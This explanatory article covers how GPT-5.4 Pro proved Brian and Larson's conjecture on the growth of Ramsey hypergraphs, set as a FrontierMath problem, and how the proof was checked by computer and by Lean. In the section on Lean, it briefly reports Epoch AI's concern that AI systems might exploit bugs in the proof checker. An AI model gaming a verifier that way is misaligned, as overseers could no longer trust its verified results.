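a·b·[C(m, 1)/C(t−1, 1) + C(m, 2)/C(t−1, 2) + … + C(m, m)/C(t−1, m)].

The model evaluates the sum with an identity that holds for all whole numbers m and N with 0 ≤ m ≤ N:

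C(m, 0)/C(N, 0) + C(m, 1)/C(N, 1) + … + C(m, m)/C(N, m) = (N+1)/(N−m+1).

For N = 3 and m = 2, the left side is 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2 and the right side is 4/2 = 2. The transcript uses the identity without proving it. It can be proved with the hockey-stick identity, as in the upper bound, or with another argument that needs almost no algebra.

Suppose N + 1 cards, m white and N − m + 1 black, are in random order around a circle. Starting from one particular black card, we count the white cards before the next black card. The next j cards are equally likely to be any j of the other N, so the chance that all of them are white is C(m, j)/C(N, j). Adding these chances for j = 1 to m gives the average length of the white run, because a run of length 3, for instance, is counted once for each of j = 1, 2 and 3.

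We can also find this average directly. Every white card belongs to the run after exactly one black card, so the run lengths always add up to m. By symmetry, each of the N − m + 1 runs has the same average length, m/(N−m+1). Adding the j = 0 term, which is 1, gives (N+1)/(N−m+1), as required.

In the frame, the cards are the blocks. The idle ones are white, the active ones are black, and N = t − 1. There are a black cards, so the sum in square brackets is m/a. The number of connecting vertices that count is therefore

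a·b·m/a = m·b,

which is exactly the idle blocks' budget. The pattern passes the test for every number of active blocks, with nothing to spare.

We can check the case t = 5, b = 12 from the table. With two active and three idle blocks, six pairs (3 vertices each), six triples (2 vertices each) and two sets of four (3 vertices each) contain exactly one active block. Together they have 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 vertices, which equals the budget of three idle blocks.

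If c further blocks are crowded, with two or more selected edges each, they also count as black cards. The average run length is then m/(a+c), so the number of connecting vertices that count falls to m·b·a/(a+c). Connecting vertices use the idle blocks' whole budget unless some blocks are crowded.

No frame on t blocks of equal budget b can have more connecting vertices. The deletion argument that limits four blocks of budget 3 to 13 connecting vertices also limits t blocks of budget b to t·b·h_t − t·b = t·b·(h_t − 1).

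### Fourteen vertices for n = 6

The case t = 3, q = 1 is small enough to check in full. The transcript doesn't contain this calculation, so the one below is derived from the general formula.

Here L_3 = 2, so each block is a copy of the three-vertex witness for n = 2, with edges {a, c} and {b, c}. Each pair of blocks gets 2/C(2, 1) = 1 connecting vertex, and the set of all three blocks gets 2/C(2, 2) = 2 connecting vertices. The total is 3 × 3 + 3 + 2 = 14 vertices.

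Let the three blocks have vertices 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Vertex 10 connects blocks 1 and 2, vertex 11 connects blocks 1 and 3, and vertex 12 connects blocks 2 and 3. Vertices 13 and 14 lie in every edge. These are the six edges:

- Block 1: {1, 3, 10, 11, 13, 14} and {2, 3, 10, 11, 13, 14}
- Block 2: {4, 6, 10, 12, 13, 14} and {5, 6, 10, 12, 13, 14}
- Block 3: {7, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14} and {8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14}

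Six edges have 64 selections. The blocks all play the same role, and so do the two edges within a block, so a count depends only on how many edges we select from each block. In the table, "2, 1, 0" means both edges of one block, one edge of another and none of the third, in any order:

| Edges selected from the three blocks | Number of selections | Blocks' own vertices that count | Connecting vertices that count | Exactly-once count |
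|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A block contributes two of its own vertices whether we select one of its edges or both. In the row "2, 1, 0", suppose we select both edges of block 1 and one edge of block 2. The two blocks then contribute four of their own vertices. Among vertices 10 to 14, only vertex 12 lies in exactly one selected edge, since vertex 11 lies in two and the others lie in three. The count is therefore 4 + 1 = 5.

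No count exceeds 6, so H(6) ≥ 14, and the exact value is 14. Page's construction gives the same hypergraph for n = 6, so it was not new in 2026. Page's circle has only three pairs of edges in this case, so any two pairs are neighbours, and the vertices they share are the ones that connect pairs of blocks in the Lubell frame.

### Repeating the construction

If the blocks are the largest possible witnesses for budget q·L_t, the lemma gives the recurrence

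H(t·q·L_t) ≥ t·H(q·L_t) + t·q·L_t·(h_t − 1).

If we divide both sides of the inequality by the total budget, t·q·L_t, we see that multiplying the budget by t raises H(n)/n, the number of vertices per unit of budget, by at least h_t − 1.

For t = 3 the increase is 5/6. The three-vertex witness for n = 2 has 3/2 vertices per unit of budget. The 14-vertex hypergraph has 14/6 = 3/2 + 5/6. Joining three copies of it takes nine connecting vertices on pairs of blocks and six on all three, which gives 42 + 15 = 57 vertices for n = 18. The next two steps are in the table, beside the older constructions and Brian and Larson's upper bound:

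| n | Trees, k_n | Page | Joining three blocks repeatedly | Upper bound n·h_n, rounded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 53 | 56 | 57 | 62 |
| 54 | 201 | 211 | 216 | 247 |
| 162 | 727 | 763 | 783 | 918 |

For general t, we can start from a witness with budget L_t and repeat the step D times. The budget is then n = L_t·t^D, and

H(n)/n ≥ H(L_t)/L_t + D·(h_t − 1).

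The number of steps is D = ln(n/L_t)/ln t. For fixed t, L_t is a constant, so this differs from ln n/ln t only by a constant. The leading term of the lower bound on H(n) is therefore

((h_t − 1)/ln t)·n ln n.

### Budgets that are not exact multiples

The recurrence covers only budgets that are multiples of t·L_t, which become rare as t grows. The smallest such budget is 2,520 for t = 10 and 232,792,560 for t = 20. To cover every n, we can round down the numbers of connecting vertices.

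To join t blocks with a total budget of M, let b = ⌊M/t⌋ and give each block a budget of b or b + 1. On each set of s blocks, put ⌊b / C(t−1, s−1)⌋ connecting vertices. Rounding down can't break the frame, because having fewer connecting vertices never increases a count. The extra unit of budget that some blocks have can't break it either.

Rounding loses less than one vertex per support, and there are fewer than 2^t supports. Using t·b in place of M loses at most another t·(h_t − 1) vertices, which is also less than 2^t. So each time we join t blocks, we add at least M·(h_t − 1) − 2·2^t connecting vertices.

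To build a witness for n, we split n into t parts, split each part into t smaller parts, and so on for D stages. The budgets at each stage add up to n, so without rounding every stage would add n·(h_t − 1) connecting vertices. Rounding matters more as the blocks get smaller, so we stop while their average budget is still at least 2^t, taking D to be the largest whole number with t^D·2^t ≤ n.

The whole construction then joins blocks fewer than t^D times, which is at most n/2^t times. Each time, the loss is less than 2·2^t vertices, so the total loss is less than 2n. Each of the final blocks can be a single edge with as many vertices as its budget allows, which adds n vertices. Because D is greater than (ln n − t ln 2)/ln t − 1, and h_t − 1 is at most ln t, the result is

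H(n) ≥ ((h_t − 1)/ln t)·n ln n − (0.7t + ln t + 1)·n.

If n is less than 2^t, the right side is negative, so the inequality is true. The model writes the last term as O_t(n), meaning at most n times a constant that may depend on t.

### How the coefficient depends on t

The leading coefficient can be written for either logarithm. Brian and Larson's lower bound has the form ½·n log₂ n, so the base-2 version is the easier one to compare with their trees:

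| Blocks joined at a time, t | Coefficient of n log₂ n, (h_t − 1)/log₂ t | Coefficient of n ln n, (h_t − 1)/ln t | Limiting ratio to k_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.759 | 1.052 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 0.781 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.838 | 1.161 |
| 20 | 0.601 | 0.867 | 1.202 |
| 100 | 0.630 | 0.909 | 1.261 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.672 | 0.969 | 1.344 |
| Limit as t grows | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 1 | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 |

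The limit follows from the size of the harmonic numbers. Since h_t is close to ln t + 0.577, h_t − 1 is close to ln t − 0.423, and

(h_t − 1)/ln t ≈ 1 − 0.423/ln t.

Larger frames do better because they need fewer stages. The upper bound on H(n)/n is h_n, which increases by about ln t when n is multiplied by t. The Lubell frame increases the number of vertices per unit of budget by only h_t − 1. The shortfall per stage is 0.193 for t = 2, 0.374 for t = 10 and 0.418 for t = 100, and it never exceeds 0.423.

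A stage with many blocks therefore loses slightly more than a stage with few, but it replaces several of those smaller stages. Suppose n grows by a factor of 10,000. With t = 10, this takes four stages, which together lose about 1.49 vertices per unit of budget. With t = 100, it takes two stages, which together lose about 0.84. With t = 10,000, it takes a single stage, which loses about 0.42.

### The proof of the conjecture

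For any fixed t, dividing the lower bound by n ln n and combining it with the upper bound n·h_n gives

(h_t − 1)/ln t − (0.7t + ln t + 1)/ln n ≤ H(n)/(n ln n) ≤ h_n/ln n.

As n grows, the right side tends to 1 and the second term on the left tends to 0. If H(n)/(n ln n) had values below 0.9 for arbitrarily large n, that would contradict the inequality for t = 64, where the first term is slightly more than 0.9. A target of 0.95 requires t to be about 4,700, and 0.99 requires about 2.3 × 10^18. Every target below 1 has a suitable t, so H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1. In other words,

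H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n),

which is Brian and Larson's conjecture.

We must first choose t to suit the target and then let n grow with t fixed. No single t works for every target, because each one leaves a gap of about 0.423/ln t however large n becomes.

The old lower bound k_n grows like n ln n/(2 ln 2) and H(n) grows like n ln n, so H(n)/k_n tends to 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386. For all sufficiently large n, the bound H(n) ≥ c·k_n therefore holds if the constant c is below 2 ln 2 and fails if c is above it.

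### Why the convergence is slow

Even a perfect construction would approach the limiting ratio of 1.386 slowly. When n is a power of two, k_n is exactly ½·n log₂ n + n, while H(n) is at most about n ln n + 0.577n. The trees have the larger linear term, which partly makes up for their smaller leading term. The upper bound is 1.25 times k_n at n = 2^10 = 1,024, 1.31 times at n = 2^20 (about a million), and 1.37 times at n = 2^100.

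Large Lubell frames also need large budgets to take effect, because they have so many supports of middle size that each receives very few vertices. For t = 20, a block needs a budget of at least C(19, 9) = 92,378 for every support to receive a vertex, so the total budget must be about 1.8 million. For t = 100, each block needs about 5 × 10^28. With smaller budgets, rounding down removes some supports.

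This trade-off appears in the explicit lower bound, where a larger t improves the first term but worsens the second. For n = 10^100, the best choice is t = 13, which guarantees just under 0.8 n ln n, compared with about 0.725 n ln n for the trees. The bound guarantees 0.9 n ln n only when n has about 3,000 digits.

We can also let t grow with n. If t is about ln n/ln ln n, the inequality shows that H(n)/(n ln n) falls short of 1 by at most a constant divided by ln ln n. This bound on the shortfall tends to 0, but very slowly. When n has 3,000 digits, ln ln n is still only about 8.8.

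## Why do the two bounds meet?

In comments that Epoch AI published, Brian says the solution mirrors the intricacy of the upper-bound proof and he is "interested in further understanding why this works out so well". One explanation is that the proof and the construction solve the same equations. Brian and Larson put weights on selections of edges, GPT-5.4 Pro put weights on sets of blocks, and the weights are the same numbers apart from a constant factor.

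This is easiest to see if we allow fractions of a vertex. The fractional problem, its solution and the duality argument below do not appear in Brian and Larson's paper or in the transcript.

### Fractions of a vertex

Take a hypergraph with t edges. The exactly-once counts depend only on which edges contain each vertex, so we can describe the hypergraph by giving each non-empty set S of edges a *weight*, the number of vertices that lie in every edge of S and in no other edge. In the fractional problem, a weight can be any non-negative number. The exactly-once weight of a selection P is the total weight of the sets that share exactly one edge with P, and it must not exceed the budget B.

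The argument in which edges are deleted in random order only involves adding up weights, so it also works for fractions. With t edges, the total weight is therefore at most B·h_t.

To reach this limit, let B = ct and give every set of s edges the weight

c / C(t−1, s−1).

These are the weights of the Lubell frame, except that single edges now have weight c. Suppose a selection contains a of the t edges and leaves out the other m = t − a. The sets of two or more edges contribute cm to the exactly-once weight, by the calculation for the frame in the transcript that Epoch AI released. The single edges contribute ca, so every non-empty selection has an exactly-once weight of ct. As in the frame, the sets of size s together weigh ct/s, so the total weight for s = 1 to t is ct·h_t. Every inequality in the upper-bound proof becomes an equality.

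For t = 3 and c = 2, the budget is 6. Each single edge has weight 2, each pair has weight 1, and the set of all three edges has weight 2:

| Edges selected | From single edges | From pairs | From all three | Exactly-once weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Two | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The total weight is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, which is 6·h_3. Since the weights are whole numbers, this is an actual hypergraph with three edges and 11 vertices.

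It also answers a question about the wireless base stations that Cervenjak and colleagues studied. If three stations cover 11 clients in this pattern, exactly six clients get service without interference, whichever stations the company switches on. Six is 1/h_3 of 11, so the share their theorem guarantees is the best possible for three stations. Scaling the weights up to whole numbers proves the same for any number of stations.

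### One system of equations for both bounds

The fractional problem is a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing the total of some unknown quantities while keeping certain weighted sums of them within limits. Here the unknowns are the weights of the sets S, and each selection P imposes one limit.

Every linear program has a *dual*, the problem of finding the best upper bound that we can prove by combining the limits. We multiply each limit by a nonnegative number, its *multiplier*, and add the results. If, for every set S, the multipliers for the selections that share exactly one edge with S add up to at least 1, this proves that the total weight is at most B times the sum of the multipliers. The best bound comes from the multipliers with the smallest sum that meet this condition.

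Brian and Larson's proof amounts to a solution of the dual. For t edges, the price of a selection of i edges is

1 / (t·C(t−1, i−1)).

For t = 3, the weight is 1/3 for a single edge, 1/6 for a pair and 1/3 for all three edges. A vertex in edge 1 alone counts in the selections {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, whose weights add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1. A vertex in edges 1 and 2 counts in {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and a vertex in all three edges counts in the three single-edge selections, so the weights again add up to 1 in both cases. All seven weights add up to 11/6, so the bound is 6 × 11/6 = 11.

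Selections of one, two and three edges have values 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. Multiplying these by 6 gives 2, 1 and 2, which are the weights in the 11-vertex hypergraph. For every t, a selection of i edges has value 1 / (t · C(t−1, i−1)), and multiplying this by ct gives its weight, c / C(t−1, i−1).

The two lists agree because the condition "S and P share exactly one edge" is symmetric in S and P. The construction needs weights for the sets such that, for every P, the sets that share exactly one edge with P have total weight B. The proof needs weights for the selections such that, for every S, the selections that share exactly one edge with S have total weight 1. Apart from the factor B, these are the same equations. Here the best solution and the best proof involve the same numbers, whereas in most linear programs only their values are equal. This gives Brian's remark a precise meaning.

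The equations have no other solution. If every non-empty selection has exactly-once weight B, then the deletion argument shows that any i edges cover a weight of B·h_i. The weight in edge 1 alone is the weight that the other t − 1 edges don't cover, which is B·h_t − B·h_(t−1) = B/t. Leaving out edges 1 and 2 uncovers B/t + B/(t−1). Of this, 2B/t lies in only one of the two edges, so the weight in both is B/(t−1) − B/t = B/(t(t−1)). The weights for larger sets follow in the same way. So we could have calculated the reciprocals of binomial coefficients from the upper bound instead of guessing them.

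### The name Lubell

The weights are also probabilities. If we put the t edges in random order with a particular edge e first, the first s edges are equally likely to be any of the C(t−1, s−1) sets of s edges that contain e. Each of these sets therefore has probability 1 / C(t−1, s−1).

A *chain* is a sequence of sets that grows by one element at a time. Lubell's 1966 proof uses chains to study families of subsets of an n-element set in which no subset contains another. A random chain from the empty set to the whole set passes through a given k-element set with probability 1 / C(n, k). It can't pass through two sets in the family, because one would contain the other. The probabilities for all the sets in the family therefore add up to at most 1.

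The binomial coefficients are largest in the middle, so the family has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members. This is Sperner's theorem. For n = 4 the limit is six. The six pairs reach it, and their probabilities add up to 6 × 1/6 = 1.

Mathematicians now use the same sum for other families. *Forbidden subposet problems with size restrictions* (2016) calls it the Lubell function, after Lubell's proof. *Diamond-free Families* (2010) treats it as the average number of members that a random chain meets. This average can exceed 1 if some members contain others.

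The binomial coefficients in the Lubell frame contain t − 1 and s − 1 because its chains start from a single edge. *The Asymptotic Bound of the Lubell Function for Diamond-free Families* (2012) assigns the weight 1 / C(n−|A|, |F|−|A|) to each set F that contains a fixed set A, where |A| is the size of A. If A has one member and n = t, this is the frame's weight with c = 1. Random chains also appear in the upper bound, since deleting edges in random order follows a chain backwards.

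### What the fractions hide

H(n) is a whole number of vertices. A hypergraph with budget n needs at most n edges, and the bound n·h_n is the fractional solution for t = n and c = 1. In that solution, when n ≥ 3, the single edges and the set of all n edges have weight 1, and every other weight is less than 1.

For n = 20, a total weight of about 71.95 is spread over more than a million sets. The 184,756 sets of ten edges have a weight of 1/92,378 each, which adds up to two vertices. Rounding every weight down leaves 21 vertices. Building a large real hypergraph requires putting whole vertices on a few dozen of the other sets, chosen so that no selection exceeds the budget.

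The 14-vertex hypergraph for n = 6 shows how this can work:

| Edges containing the vertex | Number of such sets | Fractional weight of each | Total fractional weight | Vertices in the real hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 1/5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 1/10 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 1/10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1/5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 63 | | 14.7 | 14 |

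Instead of a fifth of a vertex on each of the 15 pairs of edges, it has one vertex on each of three pairs.

The missing 0.7 of a vertex is the total price of the unused budget. Of the 63 non-empty selections, 18 leave some budget unused. Three selections of two edges leave 4 units each, at a price of 1/30 per unit. Twelve selections of three edges leave 1 unit each, and three selections of four edges leave 2 units each, all at a price of 1/60 per unit. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

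For any economical hypergraph, padded with empty edges if it has fewer than n, the gap between n·h_n and the number of vertices is the sum, over all selections, of each selection's unused budget times its weight. A family of these hypergraphs therefore reaches the leading term n ln n exactly when the weighted average of the unused share tends to zero. For Brian and Larson's trees, this average tends to about 28%.

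### Why one large frame is not enough

Another way to get a whole number of vertices is to keep t small and scale all the weights up. Since t·C(t−1, s−1) = s·C(t, s), the weight of a set of s edges can also be written as B / (s·C(t, s)). This weight is a whole number for every s only if B is a multiple of each of C(t, 1), 2·C(t, 2), …, t·C(t, t).

Nair proved in 1982 that the least common multiple of these numbers is lcm(1, 2, …, t). Farhi (2009), in *An identity involving the least common multiple of binomial coefficients*, proved an identity that gives L_t = lcm(1, …, t)/t. Hong (2009), in *Nair's and Farhi's identities involving the least common multiple of binomial coefficients*, showed that the two identities are equivalent. The identities explain why the smallest Lubell frames on five and six blocks have the same total budget, since lcm(1, …, 5) and lcm(1, …, 6) are both 60.

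The least common multiple of 1, …, t grows exponentially with t. Hong cites the fact that its natural logarithm is close to t for large t, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem. A limit of n therefore restricts t to about ln n, and the scaled-up hypergraph has n·h_t vertices, or about n ln ln n.

For example, when n = lcm(1, …, 22) = 232,792,560, a single step produces a hypergraph with 22 edges and about 3.69n vertices. The trees have more than 13n vertices, and the upper bound is about 19.8n.

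Taking a larger t and rounding the weights down doesn't help. If s − 1 and t − s are both greater than log₂ n, then C(t−1, s−1) is greater than n and the weight rounds down to zero. So only very small sets of edges and sets containing nearly all the edges keep any vertices. The small sets contribute at most about n ln ln n vertices, and the large ones fewer than n.

The 22-edge hypergraph already reaches the limit of n·h_t vertices for its number of edges. Getting close to n ln n requires so many edges that ln t is close to ln n.

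### How nesting makes up the difference

Nesting the blocks multiplies the number of edges by t at each stage, while the frame stays small. When n = 4^14 (about 268 million), the model's four-block construction has roughly 16.1n vertices.

Because of the nesting, some selections no longer use the whole budget. Apart from rounding, budget goes unused only where a frame joins idle blocks to crowded ones. When i edges are selected at random, a stage with far fewer than i blocks has almost all of them crowded and hardly any idle, while a stage with far more has hardly any crowded. So a selection usually leaves much of its budget unused only if i is close to the number of blocks at some stage.

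In the upper-bound proof, the weights of all the selections of i edges add up to 1/i, so the sizes from i to 2i have about the same total weight whether i is ten or a million. The number of blocks changes by a factor of t from one stage to the next. If t is large, most sizes are far from every stage, and selections of those sizes use nearly the whole budget. The unused part around each stage accounts for the gap between h_t − 1 and ln t, and this gap stays below 0.423 for every t. Larger t also means fewer stages, so the unused share of the budget tends to zero as t grows.

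## How was the proof checked, and what does it give for particular n?

Three separate checks support the 2026 result. Programs tested hypergraphs for particular values of n, Brian confirmed the argument, and the company Math Inc. wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version also improves the bound for small n. Together with the rounded upper bound, the improved bound gives the exact values of H(15), H(16) and H(17), and shows that H(20) is either 65 or 66.

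### Testing a hypergraph by computer

Each problem in the collection has its own *verifier*, a program that tests answers automatically. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the staff test each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions. For the hypergraph problem, the answer is a Python function that takes n and returns a list of edges. Every vertex in the list belongs to an edge, so there are no isolated vertices. The remaining steps are to count the vertices and check that no selection of edges covers more than n of them exactly once.

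A simple way to do this is to build each selection one edge at a time, keeping one list of the vertices covered once and a second list of those covered more than once. When we add an edge, any of its vertices on the first list move to the second, and any that were uncovered join the first. In the eight-vertex example, edge A puts vertices 1, 3, 4 and 5 on the first list. Adding C moves 4 and 5 to the second list and puts 6 and 7 on the first. The first list is now 1, 3, 6 and 7, so the count is 4.

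Each update is quick, but every additional edge doubles the number of selections. These are the times for a program that tests ten million selections per second:

| Edges | Selections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.003 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 2 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 31 hours |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.6 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^15 years |

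A complete test is therefore easy at n = 15, where the improvement has to begin. For n = 100, a program can try a random sample of selections, which can reveal a mistake but can't prove that the hypergraph stays within its limit. Epoch AI accepts verifiers that provide strong numerical evidence without a full proof, because requiring a proof would exclude many interesting problems.

Even with a complete test of every n up to 100, the improvement for larger n would still depend on the substitution lemma and the induction. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved in its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution, and it reports that Brian confirmed this one.

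### What the Lean version proves

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from its basic rules or from results it has already checked. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* is based on GPT-5.4 Pro's informal proof and has about 6,300 lines. Its core consists of four files:

- *Basic* defines hypergraphs, partitions, H(n) and k_n.
- *Substitution* defines frames and proves that a frame can join any blocks that stay within their budgets.
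- *Uniform* proves that H(n) ≥ (26/25)·k_n for every n ≥ 15.
- *Lubell* proves the lower bound ((h_t − 1)/log₂ t)·n log₂ n − O_t(n) for every fixed t ≥ 2.

The Lubell bound implies that H(n)/k_n eventually exceeds any constant below 2 ln 2.

Lean can't check whether a definition is the intended one, so a person still has to compare the definitions of H(n) and k_n with Brian and Larson's. That is much less work than checking the whole proof. The repository also includes a Python program that generates the hypergraphs. Lean doesn't check Python code, so testing the program's output directly is useful for catching programming errors.

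The Lean files leave out Brian and Larson's upper bound, so the limit of H(n)/(n ln n) still rests partly on their published proof.

Epoch AI did not base the collection itself on Lean because some of the problems are hard to formalize, and no one can easily predict how much work a solution will take to formalize before seeing it. It also wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at writing formal proofs, and it was concerned that AI systems might exploit bugs in Lean.

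### From 57/56 to 26/25

The factor in the model's first answer is as low as 57/56 only because of the direct check of n = 15 to 59, where n = 32 is the worst case.

The induction for n ≥ 60 would work with a much larger factor, because for these n the four-block frame adds at least 15/14 times as many connecting vertices as two rounds of halving. The ratio is smallest at n = 71, where the frame adds 75 and halving adds 70. So if H(n) ≥ c·k_n holds for n = 15 to 59 for some c ≤ 15/14 ≈ 1.071, the same induction proves it for all n ≥ 15 with the same c.

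Better hypergraphs for just these 45 starting values therefore raise the factor for every n. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* calls its treatment of the starting cases a "finite bootstrap". The table shows how many vertices the factor 26/25 requires for four of them:

| n | k_n | First answer | Needed for 26/25 | Upper bound, each term rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
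| 16 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 17 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| 32 | 112 | 114 | 117 | 119 |

In the first three rows, the number needed equals the upper bound from the deletion argument. The Lean theorem therefore settles three more values: H(15) = 45, H(16) = 50 and H(17) = 52. The bounds in Epoch AI's problem statement had allowed any value from 43 to 49 for H(15).

The row for n = 17 also shows that 26/25 is the largest factor that works for every n ≥ 15, since H(17) is 52 and k_17 is 50, a ratio of exactly 26/25. A larger factor is possible only if the statement starts at a higher n.

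For n = 32, better blocks are not enough if we join them by halving. Two 50-vertex hypergraphs for n = 16, joined with 16 connecting vertices, give 116 vertices, one fewer than the factor 26/25 requires. So the starting cases also need better ways of joining the blocks.

### The search for n = 15 to 25

For small n, rounding down the Lubell frame leaves much of the budget unused. Other patterns of whole numbers can do better, but they have no simple formula.

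Later in the transcript that Epoch AI released, the model searched for such patterns for n = 15 to 25. It built hypergraphs out of smaller ones, using inequalities like those in the frame test to keep the result within its budget. The model described these hypergraphs as the best it had found and did not claim they were the largest possible. It tested the ones for n = 15, 17 and 21 on every selection of edges (2,097,152 selections for 21 edges) and relied on the inequalities for the other values of n.

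The lower bounds below come from proved theorems and explicit constructions, not from the output of the search:

| n | Lower bound | How to obtain it | Upper bound, each term rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | Factor 26/25 | 45 |
| 16 | 50 | Factor 26/25 | 50 |
| 17 | 52 | Factor 26/25 | 52 |
| 18 | 57 | Lubell frame on three blocks of budget 6 | 58 |
| 19 | 59 | Factor 26/25 | 60 |
| 20 | 65 | Five blocks of budget 4 | 66 |
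| 21 | 67 | The hypergraph for n = 20 joined to a single vertex | 70 |
| 22 | 72 | Page's construction | 74 |
| 23 | 75 | The model's first answer | 76 |
| 24 | 82 | The model's first answer | 84 |
| 25 | 84 | The model's first answer | 87 |

No single method is best throughout this range. For example, the factor 26/25 gives 70 vertices for n = 22, while Page's construction has 72. For n = 21, the joining rule starts with the 65 vertices for n = 20 and adds two more, the new block's own vertex and a connecting vertex that lies in every edge.

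### H(20) is 65 or 66

*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* reports that its construction gives H(20) ≥ 65, which is one more than Page's bound and one less than the single challenge requires.

We can build a 65-vertex witness from five copies of the eight-vertex hypergraph, each with a budget of 4. The Lubell frame would put one connecting vertex on each pair of copies, two-thirds of a vertex on each triple, one on each set of four and four on the set of all five. Rounding down would leave none on the triples, for a total of only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 connecting vertices.

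A different pattern has 25. It puts one connecting vertex on each of the ten pairs of blocks and three on each of the five sets of four, with none on the triples or on the set of all five. Only the number of active blocks matters:

| Active blocks | Leftover budget | Pairs that count | Vertices on sets of four that count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
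| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two blocks are active, for example, a set of four contains exactly one of them only if it omits the other. There are two such sets, with three vertices each. The total never exceeds the leftover budget, so by the substitution lemma the whole hypergraph stays within 20. It has 5 × 8 + 25 = 65 vertices and 20 edges, each containing exactly 20 vertices.

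No other frame on these five blocks can add a 26th connecting vertex. If we replace each block by a single edge with four vertices of its own, the upper bound for five edges is 20·h_5 ≈ 45.7 vertices. The edges' own vertices account for 20 of these, which leaves at most 25 connecting vertices, so a 66-vertex witness would need a different structure.

Epoch AI's problem statement describes 66 as a compromise between a target that might be too easy and one that might not exist. The rounded bound allows no more than 66, so a hypergraph that meets the single challenge would be the largest possible, if it exists. No witness with 66 vertices appears to have been published.

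If we delete all unneeded edges from such a witness, as in the deletion argument, exactly 20 must remain, because 19 edges can cover at most 65 vertices. Each remaining edge has exactly one private vertex, since selecting all 20 edges may cover at most 20 vertices exactly once.

If we then keep deleting the edge with the fewest private vertices, each deletion must uncover as many vertices as the rounded bound allows. The last two edges therefore cover 30 vertices and have ten private vertices each, so each has size 20 and they share exactly ten vertices.

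We can also limit the number of vertices that lie in exactly two edges. If we select every edge except one, the other 19 private vertices all count, leaving room for only one more. Any vertex that lies in the omitted edge and exactly one other also counts, so each edge contains at most one such vertex, and there are at most ten overall. At least 36 of the 66 vertices must therefore lie in three or more edges.

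These conditions narrow a search but still leave many arrangements. A program could confirm a 66-vertex witness in well under a minute by testing all its selections. Such a program can't establish that no witness exists, so showing that H(20) is 65 would take a proof or an exhaustive search. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems in its whole collection, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that its programs could verify.

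## How much was the model's own work, and how notable is the result?

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the problem and later pointed it to Brian and Larson's conjecture. The model produced the constructions and the proofs. Brian called the solution exciting, but Epoch AI later removed the problem from its collection as not notable enough.

### What each prompt supplied

Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, and Price is the amateur in the title. Late in 2025 the two had begun giving ChatGPT open problems, picked at random from a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that Barreto expected to join a science team at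 OpenAI, the company that makes the model. The transcript that Epoch AI released lets readers judge the division of labour for themselves:

| Prompt | What Barreto and Price supplied | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| First | The definition of H(n), the bound k_n, and the goal of beating it by a constant factor from n = 15 on | The substitution lemma, the four-block frame, a proof of the factor 57/56 and a program |
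| Second | A question about how the construction grows | The leading term (13/24)·n log₂ n |
| Third | A link to the 2019 paper, and a note that it conjectures a better constant | The frame for any number of blocks, and an argument that the coefficient of n ln n can approach 1 |
| Later | A request for explicit witnesses | Hypergraphs for n = 15 to 25, found by a computer search |
| Last | A request for a self-contained report | A PDF with its source files and code |

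The first prompt closely follows Epoch AI's prompt for the full problem. Barreto and Price added an instruction not to search the internet, called the task a test, and asked for "non-trivial, novel and creative" solutions. They also asked the model to show that a suitable constant exists, but did not mention that nobody had yet done so.

This wording may have helped. *FrontierMath*, the Epoch AI post that launched a pilot version of the collection, reports that earlier models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up, and at other times tried numerical optimisation where the problem probably needed a new idea. But special wording wasn't essential, because other models later solved this problem from Epoch AI's own prompt.

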